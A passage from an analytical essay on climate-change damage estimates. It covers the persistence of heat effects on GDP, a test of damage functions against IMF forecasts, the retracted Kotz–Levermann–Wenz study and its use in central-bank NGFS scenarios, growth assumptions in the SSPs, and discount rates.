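They start from how countries acquire technology. If Q is a country's productivity and Q* that of the most advanced economies, their model is

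Q_t ∝ μ_t × (Q_{t−1})^(1−ω) × (Q*_{t−1})^ω

where μ is how effectively the country adopts and develops technology, and ω is the weight on foreign technology. If ω is 0, a country builds only on its own past, and if ω is 1, it builds only on the world's best.

Suppose heat lowers μ by 1 per cent in every future year. If ω is 1, productivity ends up 1 per cent below its old path. If ω is 0, the country loses another 1 per cent every year, or about 52 per cent after 74 years. If ω is 0.08, their estimate, the loss levels off at about 12 per cent, roughly 12 times the first year's loss. Even a weak link to foreign technology therefore stops the damage from compounding without limit.

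They estimated ω in two ways. Data on how countries' productivity follows that of the most advanced economies gave about 0.07, and the recovery of GDP after unexpectedly hot years gave 0.08. These estimates are close, but a second version of the temperature estimate, without a constant for each year, gave 0.21. The temperature data alone also can't rule out an ω of 0, because the confidence intervals are too wide, so the case against permanent growth effects depends mostly on the history of growth.

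History is fairly persuasive evidence that heat lowers the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. Productivity differs persistently from the world average in more than half of countries, but productivity growth does so in fewer than a tenth. For each extra degree of average temperature, a country's GDP per head is 8.2 per cent lower on average, but its annual growth between 1970 and 2019 was only 0.025 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Burke and colleagues' estimated curve implies that a country moving permanently from 13 to 25°C would grow about 7 percentage points a year more slowly. Yet countries that are 12 degrees hotter than others have grown only about 0.3 points a year more slowly. Something else could have offset the heat in all those countries, or they could have adapted over centuries, but either effect would have to be remarkably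 large.

To measure how long the damage lasts, Nath and colleagues tracked temperature as well as GDP. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected extra degree lowers GDP by about 1.1 per cent in the same year. Five years later, GDP is about 1.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. But the country is still about a fifth of a degree warmer than expected, so some of the later loss comes from new heat. Attributing all of it to the original hot year would overstate how long the damage from that year lasts.

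One way to estimate the long-run loss is to add up the GDP losses over ten years and divide by the total extra heat over the same period. For a country averaging 25°C, this gives a loss of about 5 per cent per degree if the model includes a separate constant for each year, and about 3 per cent if it doesn't. The standard errors are between 2 and 3.8 percentage points, so the estimates are rather uncertain.

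For 3.7°C of global warming by 2099, Nath and colleagues project a loss of 8 to 13 per cent of world GDP. Their main version, before any effect on the world's best technology, compares with the two alternatives as follows:

| Change in output by 2099 | Level effect | Effect that lasts for years | Permanent growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | −2.2% | −11.5% | −26.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −4.8% | −20.6% | −86.1% |
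| Asia | −4.0% | −18.0% | −73.3% |
| North America | −1.4% | −9.6% | −20.0% |
| Europe | +0.4% | +0.6% | +96.6% |

The regional figures are a good reason to prefer the middle column. In the last column, warming nearly doubles Europe's income, which is unlikely, and the world total includes that gain.

### Convergence without a new estimate of heat

Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution of climate damages in convergence-consistent growth projections*, reach a similar figure from the standard theory of investment. In that theory, a country that falls below its long-run path grows faster until it catches up:

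growth = g − λ × (gap between income and its long-run path)

The gap is negative when income is below the path, and λ is the speed of convergence. If λ is 0.05, a country 10 per cent below its path grows about half a percentage point faster than normal. It grows faster because machines and buildings are most profitable where they are scarce. A country that has lost some of them gets a high return on replacing them, and a country with more than its productivity can support invests less.

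If heat permanently lowers productivity, output follows a lower long-run path. Growth slows while the stock of machines and buildings shrinks to match, then returns to its normal rate. To test whether heat also has a lasting effect on growth, Harding and colleagues include both the level of temperature and its change from the previous year in one regression. A lasting effect would appear in the coefficient on the level, and they find no evidence of one.

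They use data and methods close to those of Burke and colleagues, but when they allow for convergence, they project a loss of about 8.5 per cent of world income in 2100 under very high emissions, compared with about 20 per cent without it. Inequality between countries, measured by the Gini coefficient, rises by 8 per cent instead of 118 per cent. Allowing for convergence hardly changes the estimated effect of a hot year. Most of the difference comes from projecting that effect forward, so the disagreement is more about how economies grow than about what the weather data show.

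Both of these lower estimates are based on the assumption that growth at the world's technological frontier continues much as before. Convergence helps a country that has fallen behind the others, but it can't make up the loss if heat slows invention everywhere. Nath and colleagues allow for some slowdown at the frontier, which adds less than one percentage point to the world loss, but they say they have no direct evidence on this slowdown.

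Persistence does not explain the highest estimates either. Like Nath and colleagues, Bilal and Känzig model long-lasting effects on the level of GDP, but they estimate a loss of over 20 per cent per degree, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 per cent in Nath and colleagues. Their estimate is higher because they measure global temperature instead of each country's own. Settling the question of persistence would bring DICE and Burke much closer together but would barely narrow this gap.

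The countries harmed most by lasting warming may also differ from those harmed most by a single hot year. Nguyen (2026), in *Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output*, finds larger long-run losses in economies that rely heavily on capital, especially long-lived capital. Many rich countries do, so they may fare worse in a hotter climate than their apparent resilience to a single hot year suggests.

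### Checking the damage against IMF forecasts

Emmerling and colleagues' test of damage functions is also relevant to whether a hot year lowers output for good. They used the IMF's growth forecasts for more than 180 countries as a substitute for growth without climate damage, and found no sign that the IMF systematically used climate projections in the forecasts they tested.

A placebo test that replaces actual growth with forecast growth supports using them this way. The curve that Burke and colleagues found is absent from forecasts made a year or more ahead. It appears, but more weakly, in forecasts made in the autumn of the same year, when forecasters could already see part of the damage. A regression by Kahn and colleagues gave much the same result, apart from one stray effect in the five-year forecasts. This is good evidence that hot years affect growth, but it doesn't show whether output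 recovers.

In the main test, Emmerling and colleagues subtracted each function's losses from forecasts made from 2010 to 2014 for the five years that followed. Before any correction, the average error was 6.25 per cent of GDP per head in the year of the forecast. The table shows how much various corrections would have reduced it, including one from COACCH, a structural model:

| Correction to the forecasts | Reduction in average error |
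|---|---|
| Subtract the IMF's average optimism | 9.0% |
| Howard and Sterner, 2025 version | 5.8% |
| COACCH | 2.6% |
| DICE-2023 | 1.0% |
| Burke and colleagues | 0.6% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 0.6% |
| Bilal and Känzig | −4.0% (larger error) |

The best damage function removes about 6 per cent of the error. Lowering every forecast by the IMF's average overestimate removes 9 per cent, and this requires hindsight but no knowledge of the climate. The damage functions help mainly by lowering all forecasts, and several make the differences between countries harder to explain. The high score for Howard and Sterner is therefore weak evidence that their damage estimate is right. A function that correctly identified which countries would fall short of their forecasts would be much more convincing.

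The test is more informative about the function from Bilal and Känzig, which implies falling incomes in countries such as Canada and Japan. In some of these countries, growth even exceeded the IMF's forecast. For the implied losses to be real, the countries would have to have been heading for much faster growth than professional forecasters predicted, even though forecasters usually overestimate growth.

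Emmerling and colleagues also used the test to weight five damage functions, giving more weight to those that had improved the forecasts most. From the weighted average, they estimated that warming after 2010 had lowered the EU's GDP in 2023 by about 1.0 per cent. Losses in member states range from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent and are largest in the south. Howard and Sterner's function has 55 per cent of the weight, probably in part because the IMF's forecasts were optimistic. When Emmerling and colleagues used looser criteria and included two more functions, the estimated loss rose to 1.5 per cent.

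### Five years and seventy-five

The forecast test covers only 2011 to 2019, when the world warmed by about 0.2°C in total, and over five years a level effect and a growth effect look nearly the same. Take a world that warms by 0.04°C a year. In one version, each degree lowers the level of output by 1 per cent, and in the other it lowers annual growth by 1 percentage point:

| Loss of output | Level effect | Growth effect |
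|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| After 75 years | 3% | 68% |

After five years, the two versions differ by 0.4 per cent of GDP, which would be very hard to detect because the average IMF forecast is wrong by about 10 per cent of GDP by its fifth year. Averaging across many countries removes some of that error, but not the part they share, and forecasts just one year ahead have on average been 0.9 percentage points too high.

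The test can therefore count against a function that implies large losses within a few years, as it does to some extent against Bilal and Känzig's. It provides very little evidence about losses that build up slowly. Burke and colleagues' function passes because it implies little damage over any five years, yet it gives a loss of 23 per cent by 2100.

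## The retracted 2024 estimate and the central-bank scenarios built on it

*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2023), an influential study, took a middle position on persistence, in which damage from warming builds up for about ten years and then stops growing. It projected that average income in 2049 would be 19 per cent lower than without climate change. *Nature* published the paper in April 2024, and seven months later a network of central banks based its scenarios on it. The authors retracted the paper in December 2025, after other researchers had traced most of the projected loss to faulty data from Uzbekistan.

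### Ten years of damage in 1,660 regions

Most earlier statistical estimates used one temperature and one GDP figure per country. Kotz and colleagues of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany matched output data for 1,660 regions, such as American states and Chinese provinces, in 83 countries with daily weather from 1979 to 2019. They included five weather features: average temperature, how much temperature varies from day to day, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall.

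With temperature alone, a simplified version of their regression is

growth_t = c + β₀ΔT_t + β₁ΔT_{t−1} + … + β₁₀ΔT_{t−10} + error

where ΔT is the change in temperature from one year to the next. Unlike in the regression by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, growth here depends on how much the temperature has recently changed, not on how hot the year is, so the damage stops building up about ten years after the warming stops.

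If every coefficient is −0.5, a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 0.5 per cent in the first year and by another 0.5 per cent in each of the next ten, a total of 5.5 per cent. If the temperature instead returns to normal after one hot year, output stays 0.5 per cent lower for ten more years and then recovers completely. The loss from lasting warming is the sum of all the coefficients, so it depends heavily on how many lags the regression includes and whether the later coefficients are right.

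Kotz and colleagues found significant effects for up to eight to ten years after a change in temperature and about four years after a change in rainfall. They described this as a "robust lower-bound" on persistence, because a regression of this kind cannot produce permanent growth effects. The estimate of damage can still be much too large, however, if bad data distort the later coefficients and inflate their sum.

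They then combined the regression with 21 climate models and two emissions scenarios, one with very high emissions and one that limits warming to about 2°C. The projected losses in the two scenarios were statistically indistinguishable until 2049, so they called the damage up to that year "committed". The 19 per cent loss had a likely range of 11 to 29 per cent. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three.

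The losses were about 11 per cent in Europe and North America, and 22 per cent in Africa and South Asia. A version using only average temperature put the global loss at 13 per cent. Most of the difference came from day-to-day temperature swings, and rainfall added less than one percentage point. The estimate left out sea-level rise, tropical cyclones, heatwaves and tipping points.

The 19 per cent is an average of regional losses weighted by population, so it is not exactly the share of world GDP lost. Kotz and colleagues put the damage at $38 trillion a year in 2049, with a likely range of $19 trillion to $59 trillion. These figures are in 2005 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. The estimated damage was about six times the $6 trillion that limiting warming to 2°C would cost in 2050.

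If damage up to 2049 is nearly the same whatever happens to emissions, spending $6 trillion on cutting them does not avoid $38 trillion of damage in that year, so comparing the two figures is not a cost-benefit test. The economic case for cutting emissions comes from the losses after 2049, when the two scenarios diverge. By 2100, the projected loss reached 62 per cent under very high emissions, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, according to critics quoted by Retraction Watch (2025).

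### How the estimate reached central banks

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and financial supervisors, with 141 members in 2024. Since 2020 it has published climate scenarios that supervisors and banks can use in stress tests, which estimate how loans and investments would perform under adverse conditions.

In November 2024, NGFS (2024) released the fifth version of its long-term scenarios, called Phase V, with a damage function based on Kotz, Levermann and Wenz. The previous version had used an older function by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz that covered only changes in average temperature. The losses rose sharply:

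| Loss of world GDP | Phase IV | Phase V |
|---|---|---|
| 2050, current policies | 5% | 15% |
| 2050, net zero emissions by mid-century | 2% | 7% |
| End of the century, 3°C of warming | 7–14% | 30% |

The earlier range for 3°C comes from Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*. The projected 2050 loss under current policies increased by roughly 10 percentage points, of which higher projected temperatures account for only 1.5. In a shorter overview of the same release, NGFS (2024) attributes most of the revision to persistence, meaning that a climate shock now continues to lower output for ten years.

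The increase from 5 to 15 per cent understates how different the two damage functions are. Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska explain in *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* that the earlier scenarios used the 95th percentile of the old function because its median seemed too low. Phase V uses the median of the new one. The new function's median was therefore about three times as high as the old function's 95th percentile.

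Aerts and colleagues work at the European Central Bank, and Livio Stracca chaired the NGFS group that produced the scenarios. They liked the new function because it used more recent and detailed data and included more kinds of weather and longer-lasting effects. They also argued that a high estimate suits a risk assessment. In their comparison of published damage functions, another 1°C of warming costs between 1 and 25 per cent of world GDP, and the estimate by Kotz and colleagues is near the top of that range but not the highest.

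The last argument is reasonable for a stress test, which checks whether a bank could survive a bad outcome. But the foreword to Phase V also said the scenarios "now more accurately reflect current reality" because of the new function. An estimate chosen partly because it is high shouldn't also be presented as a best estimate, and many readers will have taken it as one.

The NGFS was also relying on work by its own modellers. PIK is one of its academic partners, and the Phase V acknowledgements list both Maximilian Kotz and Leonie Wenz. This arrangement is common because the people who build a damage function are well placed to apply it, but it made an outside check more important.

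The NGFS warned users about the uncertainty and advised them not to rely on the scenarios alone for a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. It also calculated that, with a 30 per cent loss by 2100, world GDP would still grow by more than 150 per cent, compared with 215 per cent without climate change. These figures are inconsistent. An economy that grows by 215 per cent reaches 3.15 times its present size, and taking 30 per cent off that leaves 2.2 times, or growth of about 120 per cent. The NGFS probably took 30 per cent off the growth (215 × 0.7 = 150) instead of off GDP.

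It is less clear how much the estimate affected bank supervision. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists stress tests by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and others, all of which used earlier versions of the scenarios. The result spread quickly outside finance. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024), for example, repeated both the range of 11 to 29 per cent and the claim that damage outweighs mitigation costs sixfold.

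### Uzbekistan

In August 2025, *Nature* published *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, a critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang. Solomon Hsiang is one of the three economists who estimated a 23 per cent loss by 2100, so at least one of the critics considers climate damage substantial.

The three critics checked the projection by removing one country at a time from the data and rerunning the analysis, the Daily Herald reports. Removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19 to 6 per cent in 2050 and from 62 to 23 per cent in 2100, according to The Daily Climate. Removing any other country barely changed the projection.

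In the dataset, Uzbekistan's GDP fell by almost 90 per cent in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90 per cent in 2010. In World Bank figures, according to Fergana's *Nature*, national growth stayed between −0.2 and 7.7 per cent a year. PIK later acknowledged errors in the dataset's figures for 1995 to 1999. If those figures were about ten times too high, the return to correct ones in 2000 would look like a 90 per cent collapse.

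A dozen or so regions out of 1,660 could do this because a regression chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If growth in an ordinary region is typically 3 percentage points away from the prediction, an error of 90 points is 30 times as large and counts 900 times as much. The coefficients will therefore shift a long way to fit such a year.

The ten lags probably made this worse. The regression relates each year's growth to eleven changes in temperature, so one false collapse can distort eleven coefficients, which the projection then adds up. Uzbekistan's regions also have similar weather and data errors, so the errors would tend to push the estimates in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

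### Why 1,660 regions are not 1,660 experiments

A week later, *Nature* published a second critique in *Matters Arising*, by Schötz (2025), a mathematician at PIK and the Technical University of Munich. Schötz argued that Kotz and colleagues had underestimated their uncertainty because they treated regions as more independent than they are. Bavaria and Saxony, for example, share a national government, a currency and most recessions, and usually have hot summers in the same years, so data from both provide less evidence than data from two unrelated places.

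A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If each country has m regions, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than it would be with independent regions by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ_w × ρ_g

where ρ_w is the correlation of the weather between regions of the same country, and ρ_g is the correlation of the part of growth that the regression leaves unexplained. The data have 20 regions per country on average. If ρ_w were 0.8 and ρ_g were 0.5, the factor would be 8.6, and the true margin of error would be almost three times as wide as the one calculated for independent regions.

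These correlations are only an illustration, but Schötz concluded that the projected damage was no longer statistically significant after a proper correction. With these data and this method, one cannot tell a large loss from none.

The two critiques identify problems that need separate corrections. Accurate data for Uzbekistan would fix the inflated central estimate, but the margin of error would still be too narrow.

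### From 19 to 17 per cent, and then a retraction

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, added controls that limit the influence of anomalies, and allowed for some correlation between regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) compares the results:

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
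| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damage, 2005 international dollars | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with mitigation costs | 6 times | 5 times |

The dollar figure fell proportionally more than the percentage because the revised losses are even more concentrated in poor regions, where the same percentage loss amounts to less money. The revised range appears in Altiorem's summary.

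The small change from 19 to 17 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 6 per cent that Bearpark and colleagues got by leaving Uzbekistan out. Once its figures are correct, one small country should not change a world estimate much, so most of the gap between 6 and 17 per cent probably comes from the other changes to the regression. Those changes may well be improvements, but an estimate that nearly triples with the choice of controls is not very robust.

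The revised range is wider, and it covers only about two thirds of the probability. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of no loss rises from 1 or 2 per cent under the original range to about 7 to 10 per cent under the revised one.

Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision did not resolve the issue, because it still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. PIK (2025) sent the outlet the authors' explanation that they chose a 500 km cut-off for their main analysis because correlations weaken with distance. They also report results with a 1,000 km cut-off and with regions grouped by country, as Schötz had suggested. Grouping by country seems the better main choice, because a rise in American interest rates affects both California and New York, which are about 4,000 km apart.

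Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted their 2024 paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and that the authors will submit a new version for peer review. No journal appears to have published one yet, and the latest version is still the August 2025 revision, which has not been peer reviewed.

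After the critiques appeared, the NGFS told users of Phase V that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". In November, NGFS (2025) listed the affected outputs, including every estimate of GDP loss that relies on the disputed function. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to "be aware" of the retraction when interpreting the results, but did not withdraw the scenarios or return to the old function. It promised a new method in the next version, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee.

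In late October 2026, the latest entries on the NGFS publications list did not yet include that version. Phase V therefore still seems to be the current set of long-term scenarios, even though the paper behind its damage function has been retracted. The parts of Phase V that depend only on climate policy and energy prices are mostly unaffected, as are the separate short-term scenarios and the estimates for individual hazards such as floods and droughts.

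### How much of the finding is left

Kotz and colleagues say other research agrees with their main conclusions that climate change does substantial economic harm, that the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and that it falls mostly on poor countries that have emitted little. Much other work supports the first and third conclusions, but the second depends more on the size of the loss. If the damage shrinks in proportion to the 6 per cent estimate, it would be about $12 trillion a year. That is still twice the mitigation cost they used, although their comparison gives little information about what emission cuts would gain by 2049.

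The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is much harsher. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, he argues that *Nature* knew of the flaws for more than 18 months before the retraction, and that the NGFS should have told users to ignore Phase V altogether. He also criticises the Associated Press for reporting that the errors had inflated the estimated loss only slightly. He cites a warning from Lint Barrage, co-author of the current version of DICE, that researchers can feel expected to find large estimates.

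Pielke is right that the checks failed. Removing one country at a time is a routine test, but the authors, the reviewers and the NGFS do not seem to have acted on it before the paper reached central banks. He is also right that "19 became 17" is a poor summary of what happened. Ignoring all of Phase V goes too far, since many of its outputs were calculated without the disputed function, but continued use of the GDP losses calculated with it is hard to justify.

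*Climate economics isn't broken*, by the Climate Institute at the French business school EDHEC, gives a more favourable assessment. It reports that the institute's own estimates, which use different data and so avoid the error in Uzbekistan, agree with those of Kotz and colleagues in sign and order of magnitude. The institute's estimates build on work by Nicolas Schneider, whose *A Method for Reprojecting SSP–RCP-based Macroeconomic Damages* describes how he adapts damage estimates for more than 3,400 regions to the NGFS scenarios.

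This is useful evidence that substantial losses do not depend on one faulty dataset. It doesn't show that 17 per cent is right, because losses of 6 and 17 per cent are the same order of magnitude for most purposes. Using twice as many regions also doesn't answer Schötz's objection, since smaller regions tend to be even more alike. When Neal and colleagues refitted the regression to national data with local weather alone, they estimated a loss of only 11 per cent in 2100, relative to rapid emission cuts.

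According to Pielke, Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, was the first to report flaws in the paper to *Nature*. Hopper objects to the lags themselves. In his 2026 critique, as summarised by EDHEC Climate Institute, he argues that adding up the effects of so many years without letting them fade probably exaggerates the damage, and that a model with fewer lags would be better. Banks have an interest in milder stress tests, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

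Kotz and colleagues had anticipated part of Hopper's objection. In their original paper, statistical criteria that penalise unnecessary terms favoured eight to ten lags, and a version that limited how much the coefficients could change from year to year gave similar totals. But both tests used data that still contained the false collapse in Uzbekistan, so they are weak support for the later lags. Those lags also did most to raise the NGFS estimates. If the effects of a temperature change really fade after two or three years, much of the increase between Phase IV and Phase V would disappear even with error-free data.

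## How fast the world economy is assumed to grow

In the central-bank scenarios, the baseline world economy more than triples by 2100, so a 30 per cent climate loss would still leave it more than twice its present size. Economists who study climate damage rarely estimate this growth themselves, and most take it from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways.

### How the standard income paths are built

Demographers turn each pathway's storyline into numbers for births, deaths, migration and schooling, and economists use these to project income.

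KC (2024) lists the demographic assumptions. SSP1 combines low mortality with rapid progress in education. In SSP3, mortality is high, few people migrate and school enrolment rates stay constant. SSP2 is in the middle on all of these. Education affects income because better-educated workers produce more.

Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024), in *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, describe the second step, which OECD economists carry out for 192 countries. GDP depends on the number of workers, their education, the stock of machines and buildings, income from natural resources, and productivity, meaning how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity moves towards a frontier, the level the country could reach in the long run:

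TFP this year = TFP last year × (F / TFP last year)^s

TFP is total factor productivity, F is last year's frontier and s is the speed of convergence. If s were 0.02, a country at half its frontier would raise its productivity by 1.4 per cent a year, and one at 90 per cent by 0.2 per cent. The frontier rises at a common rate, adjusted for how each country regulates its markets. Countries that trade more converge faster.

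The storylines change these settings. SSP1 and SSP5 have fast productivity growth and fast catching up, while in SSP3 countries trade less and poor ones catch up slowly. The original versions give roughly these paths for the average person, starting from about $10,000 in 2010 (in 2005 international dollars):

| Pathway | Average growth per year | World income per head in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | 2.4% | $80,000 |
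| SSP2, middle of the road | 2% | $60,000 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | 1% | $20,000 |
| SSP4, inequality | 1.5% | $40,000 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | 3% | $140,000 |

The world economy grows in all five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which assume that poor countries catch up and that nothing seriously interrupts their growth. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, object that poor countries have not grown this way in the past. Many developing economies have been through wars, debt crises or decades of stagnation. The assumption of catch-up matters a good deal for damage estimates, because most of the poor countries expected to catch up are hot.

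### What version 3 changed

The SSP community released version 3 of the population and income projections in 2024 and revised it in May 2025. *Basic Drivers* (2025), the official note from IIASA, which hosts the data, says the update includes the pandemic and other recent events and represents migration better. Dellink and colleagues kept the storylines and most of the method. They used IMF and OECD forecasts up to 2028 and newer data on price differences between countries.

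In an example from Dellink and colleagues, using newer price data to rescale the old projections multiplies Ghana's income by about 2.5 and that of the United States by about 1.3. The revision doesn't change actual incomes, but it does change projected growth decades ahead, because in the convergence formula a country closer to its frontier has less catching up to do.

Crespo Cuaresma (2024) updated a separate set of income projections for the same five storylines and found lower average income per head in every one. The new population projections assume slower progress in education, which also slows convergence, and productivity rises later and by less. The current release takes its GDP figures from the OECD team, whose original projections were on average the more optimistic of the two sets. Older damage studies, including the one behind the 23 per cent loss, used the original projections,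 so their baselines are now out of date.

### Putting odds on growth

The pathways have no probabilities, so readers cannot use them to judge how likely 3 per cent growth is compared with 1 per cent.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, asked a panel of economists for forecasts and compared the answers with a statistical analysis of long-run trends. Their median forecast is that world income per head will grow by 2.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the median rate, income per head would grow 6.5-fold over the period. Rates one standard deviation below and above the median would give 2.4-fold and 17-fold growth, a range about as wide as that of all the SSPs.

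Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, rely on history alone. They use data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, filter out business cycles and other fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, and split each country's income into two parts:

log income per head = global factor + the country's own position

The global factor closely follows average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country's own position drifts back towards a common average, but for most countries, closing half of any gap would take between 78 and 502 years. The OECD economists assume that each country converges to its own frontier, so the two speeds are not directly comparable. Still, the historical record gives little support for rapid catching up.

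Müller and colleagues expect world income per head to grow by 2.0 per cent a year over the next century, with a two-in-three chance that the rate falls between 1.1 and 3.0 per cent. The expert survey gave almost the same result. This agreement gives more confidence in the middle of the range than in its width, which depends heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand because more than a century of data contains almost no information on how much the long-run growth rate drifts. When they tested the model using data up to 1977, about half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range relative to the global factor. Tests starting in 1987 and 1997 went much better.

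Resources for the Future, an American research institute, combined the two approaches to calculate the social cost of carbon. Its team interviewed ten experts on growth for about two hours each (Rennert, Prest and Pizer, 2021). The experts first answered eleven questions to which the team already knew the answers, so that the team could give more weight to the experts who judged their own uncertainty well. They then gave a median and a range for OECD income per head in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Most expected slower growth than in the past hundred years.

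The team took 2,000 possible futures from the statistical model and made those that matched the experts' answers more likely. The weight given to the experts' answers rises from zero in 2030 to 100 per cent in 2200, so it is about 40 per cent in 2100. This reweighting lowers projected growth noticeably. The median path for world income per head is only slightly above SSP3, the most pessimistic pathway, and the SSPs barely cover the lower half of the range.

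For the United States alone, the same projections average about 1.5 per cent growth a year between 2030 and 2100. Kopits and colleagues find them closest to SSP1 and SSP5, though somewhat lower. This suggests that the disagreement about world growth is mainly about poorer countries.

Subtracting climate damage from these forecasts, when they are used as a baseline, counts some of it twice. The interviewers asked for growth without further climate damage, but only two of the ten experts gave adjusted figures. Several others said climate change was a main reason for their low-growth scenarios but could not separate its effect from everything else. The two experts' adjustments were small, so the error is probably modest in the median and larger at the pessimistic end.

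### Have the scenarios been too optimistic?

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compared the scenarios with what happened between 2005 and 2017. Income per head grew more slowly than in any of the SSP baselines, in every region of the world. Growth in an older set of scenarios, from the IPCC's fifth report, was also mostly too high everywhere except Asia.

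The scenarios overestimated growth in developing regions by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year. Leaving out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009 removes nearly all of the error for OECD countries. It makes little difference in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, where events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis contributed more to the error.

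Another reply is that twelve years are a weak guide to growth over a century. If a scenario overestimates growth by 1 percentage point a year for 15 years, the economy needs only about 0.75 points of extra growth a year to catch up by 2040, and less than 0.2 points to catch up by 2100. In the forecasts from Christensen and colleagues, income could overtake the highest scenario. Burgess and colleagues accept that strong growth could close the gap by 2100 but doubt that it will, because populations are ageing, debts are high, recessions will recur and official forecasters have tended to be too optimistic. A later paper led by Burgess argues that slower growth in rich countries is inevitable, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Slowing Ahead*.

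If the economy never makes up the shortfall but otherwise grows as projected, it will be about 14 per cent smaller than the scenario projects in every later year. That gap is as large as many of the climate losses economists subtract from the scenario. The 2024 update deals with part of the problem by starting the projections from recent data. It does less about the assumption of smooth catching up, where the errors were largest.

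The record since 2005 is therefore decent evidence against treating SSP1 or SSP5 as the expected future, but weak evidence against assuming 2 per cent growth. That rate is close to SSP2 and to the middle of both probabilistic forecasts as they stood before Resources for the Future lowered the second one.

### Four ways growth changes the damage

Besides setting the size of the economy that a percentage loss applies to, growth affects emissions. The Kaya identity splits emissions into four factors:

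CO₂ = population × GDP per head × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

If nothing else changes, 10 per cent more income means 10 per cent more emissions. Christensen and colleagues concluded that there was a more than 35 per cent chance that emissions would push carbon dioxide concentrations above those in the most severe standard scenario, according to a University of Illinois press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018). But that requires emissions per unit of income to stay high. Burgess and colleagues reply that the highest scenarios assume a huge expansion of coal, which has become implausible however fast incomes grow.

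Rich countries can also afford to replace their power stations sooner. When Resources for the Future surveyed another ten experts about emissions, several thought rapid growth would raise emissions until at least 2050 and then probably bring complete decarbonisation. Slow growth would hold emissions down at first but delay the switch to clean energy. Faster growth therefore probably means more warming by 2070, but it could either raise or lower emissions late in the century.

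Higher incomes also help people adapt, because they can buy air conditioning, build sea walls or leave farming. Most simple damage functions ignore this. In DICE the percentage loss depends only on temperature, so a country that becomes five times as rich still loses the same share of its income at a given temperature. Findings from studies of past hot years differ on how much income helps.

Assumptions about adaptation can make a large difference to damage estimates. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) attributes only $2 of its $185-a-tonne social cost of carbon to sea-level rise. This is partly because the sea responds slowly to emissions, and partly because the coastal model assumes that every region plans ahead and chooses the best available response, which is optimistic about coastal governments.

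The last route is the discount rate. Economists often set it with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate, ρ is how much less people's well-being counts simply because they live later, g is the growth of consumption per head, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The rule gives less weight to losses in 2100 if people are expected to be richer by then.

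Rennert, Errickson and colleagues use 0.2 per cent for ρ and 1.24 for η. The table applies those values to a loss of 10 per cent of GDP in 2100, seen from 2026, with a constant population:

| Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 in 2100 | Loss as a share of today's GDP | The same, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 35 cents | 21% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 14 cents | 43% | 6.1% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 6 cents | 89% | 5.2% |

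Faster growth makes the dollar loss more than four times as large but reduces its present value by more than a quarter. The larger economy and the higher discount rate would almost exactly cancel out if η were 1, but when η is above 1, the higher discount rate has the larger effect. This is why paths with low growth contribute substantially to the social cost of carbon, as Rennert and colleagues point out, even though the world in those paths has less to lose.

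The choice of ρ and η affects the estimate more than most of the climate science does. Raising ρ to 0.8 per cent and η to 1.57 lowers the 2022 paper's estimate from $185 to $80 a tonne, with the same assumptions about growth, warming and damage.

### The world economy in 2070 and 2100

The next table sets the economy of 2026 at 1 and shows its size after losses of 3, 20 and 50 per cent. The 3 per cent loss is close to the DICE estimate for 3°C, the 20 per cent loss to the compounding loss estimated by Burke and colleagues, and the 50 per cent loss to the highest published figures.

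| Year | Baseline growth | No climate loss | 3% loss | 20% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
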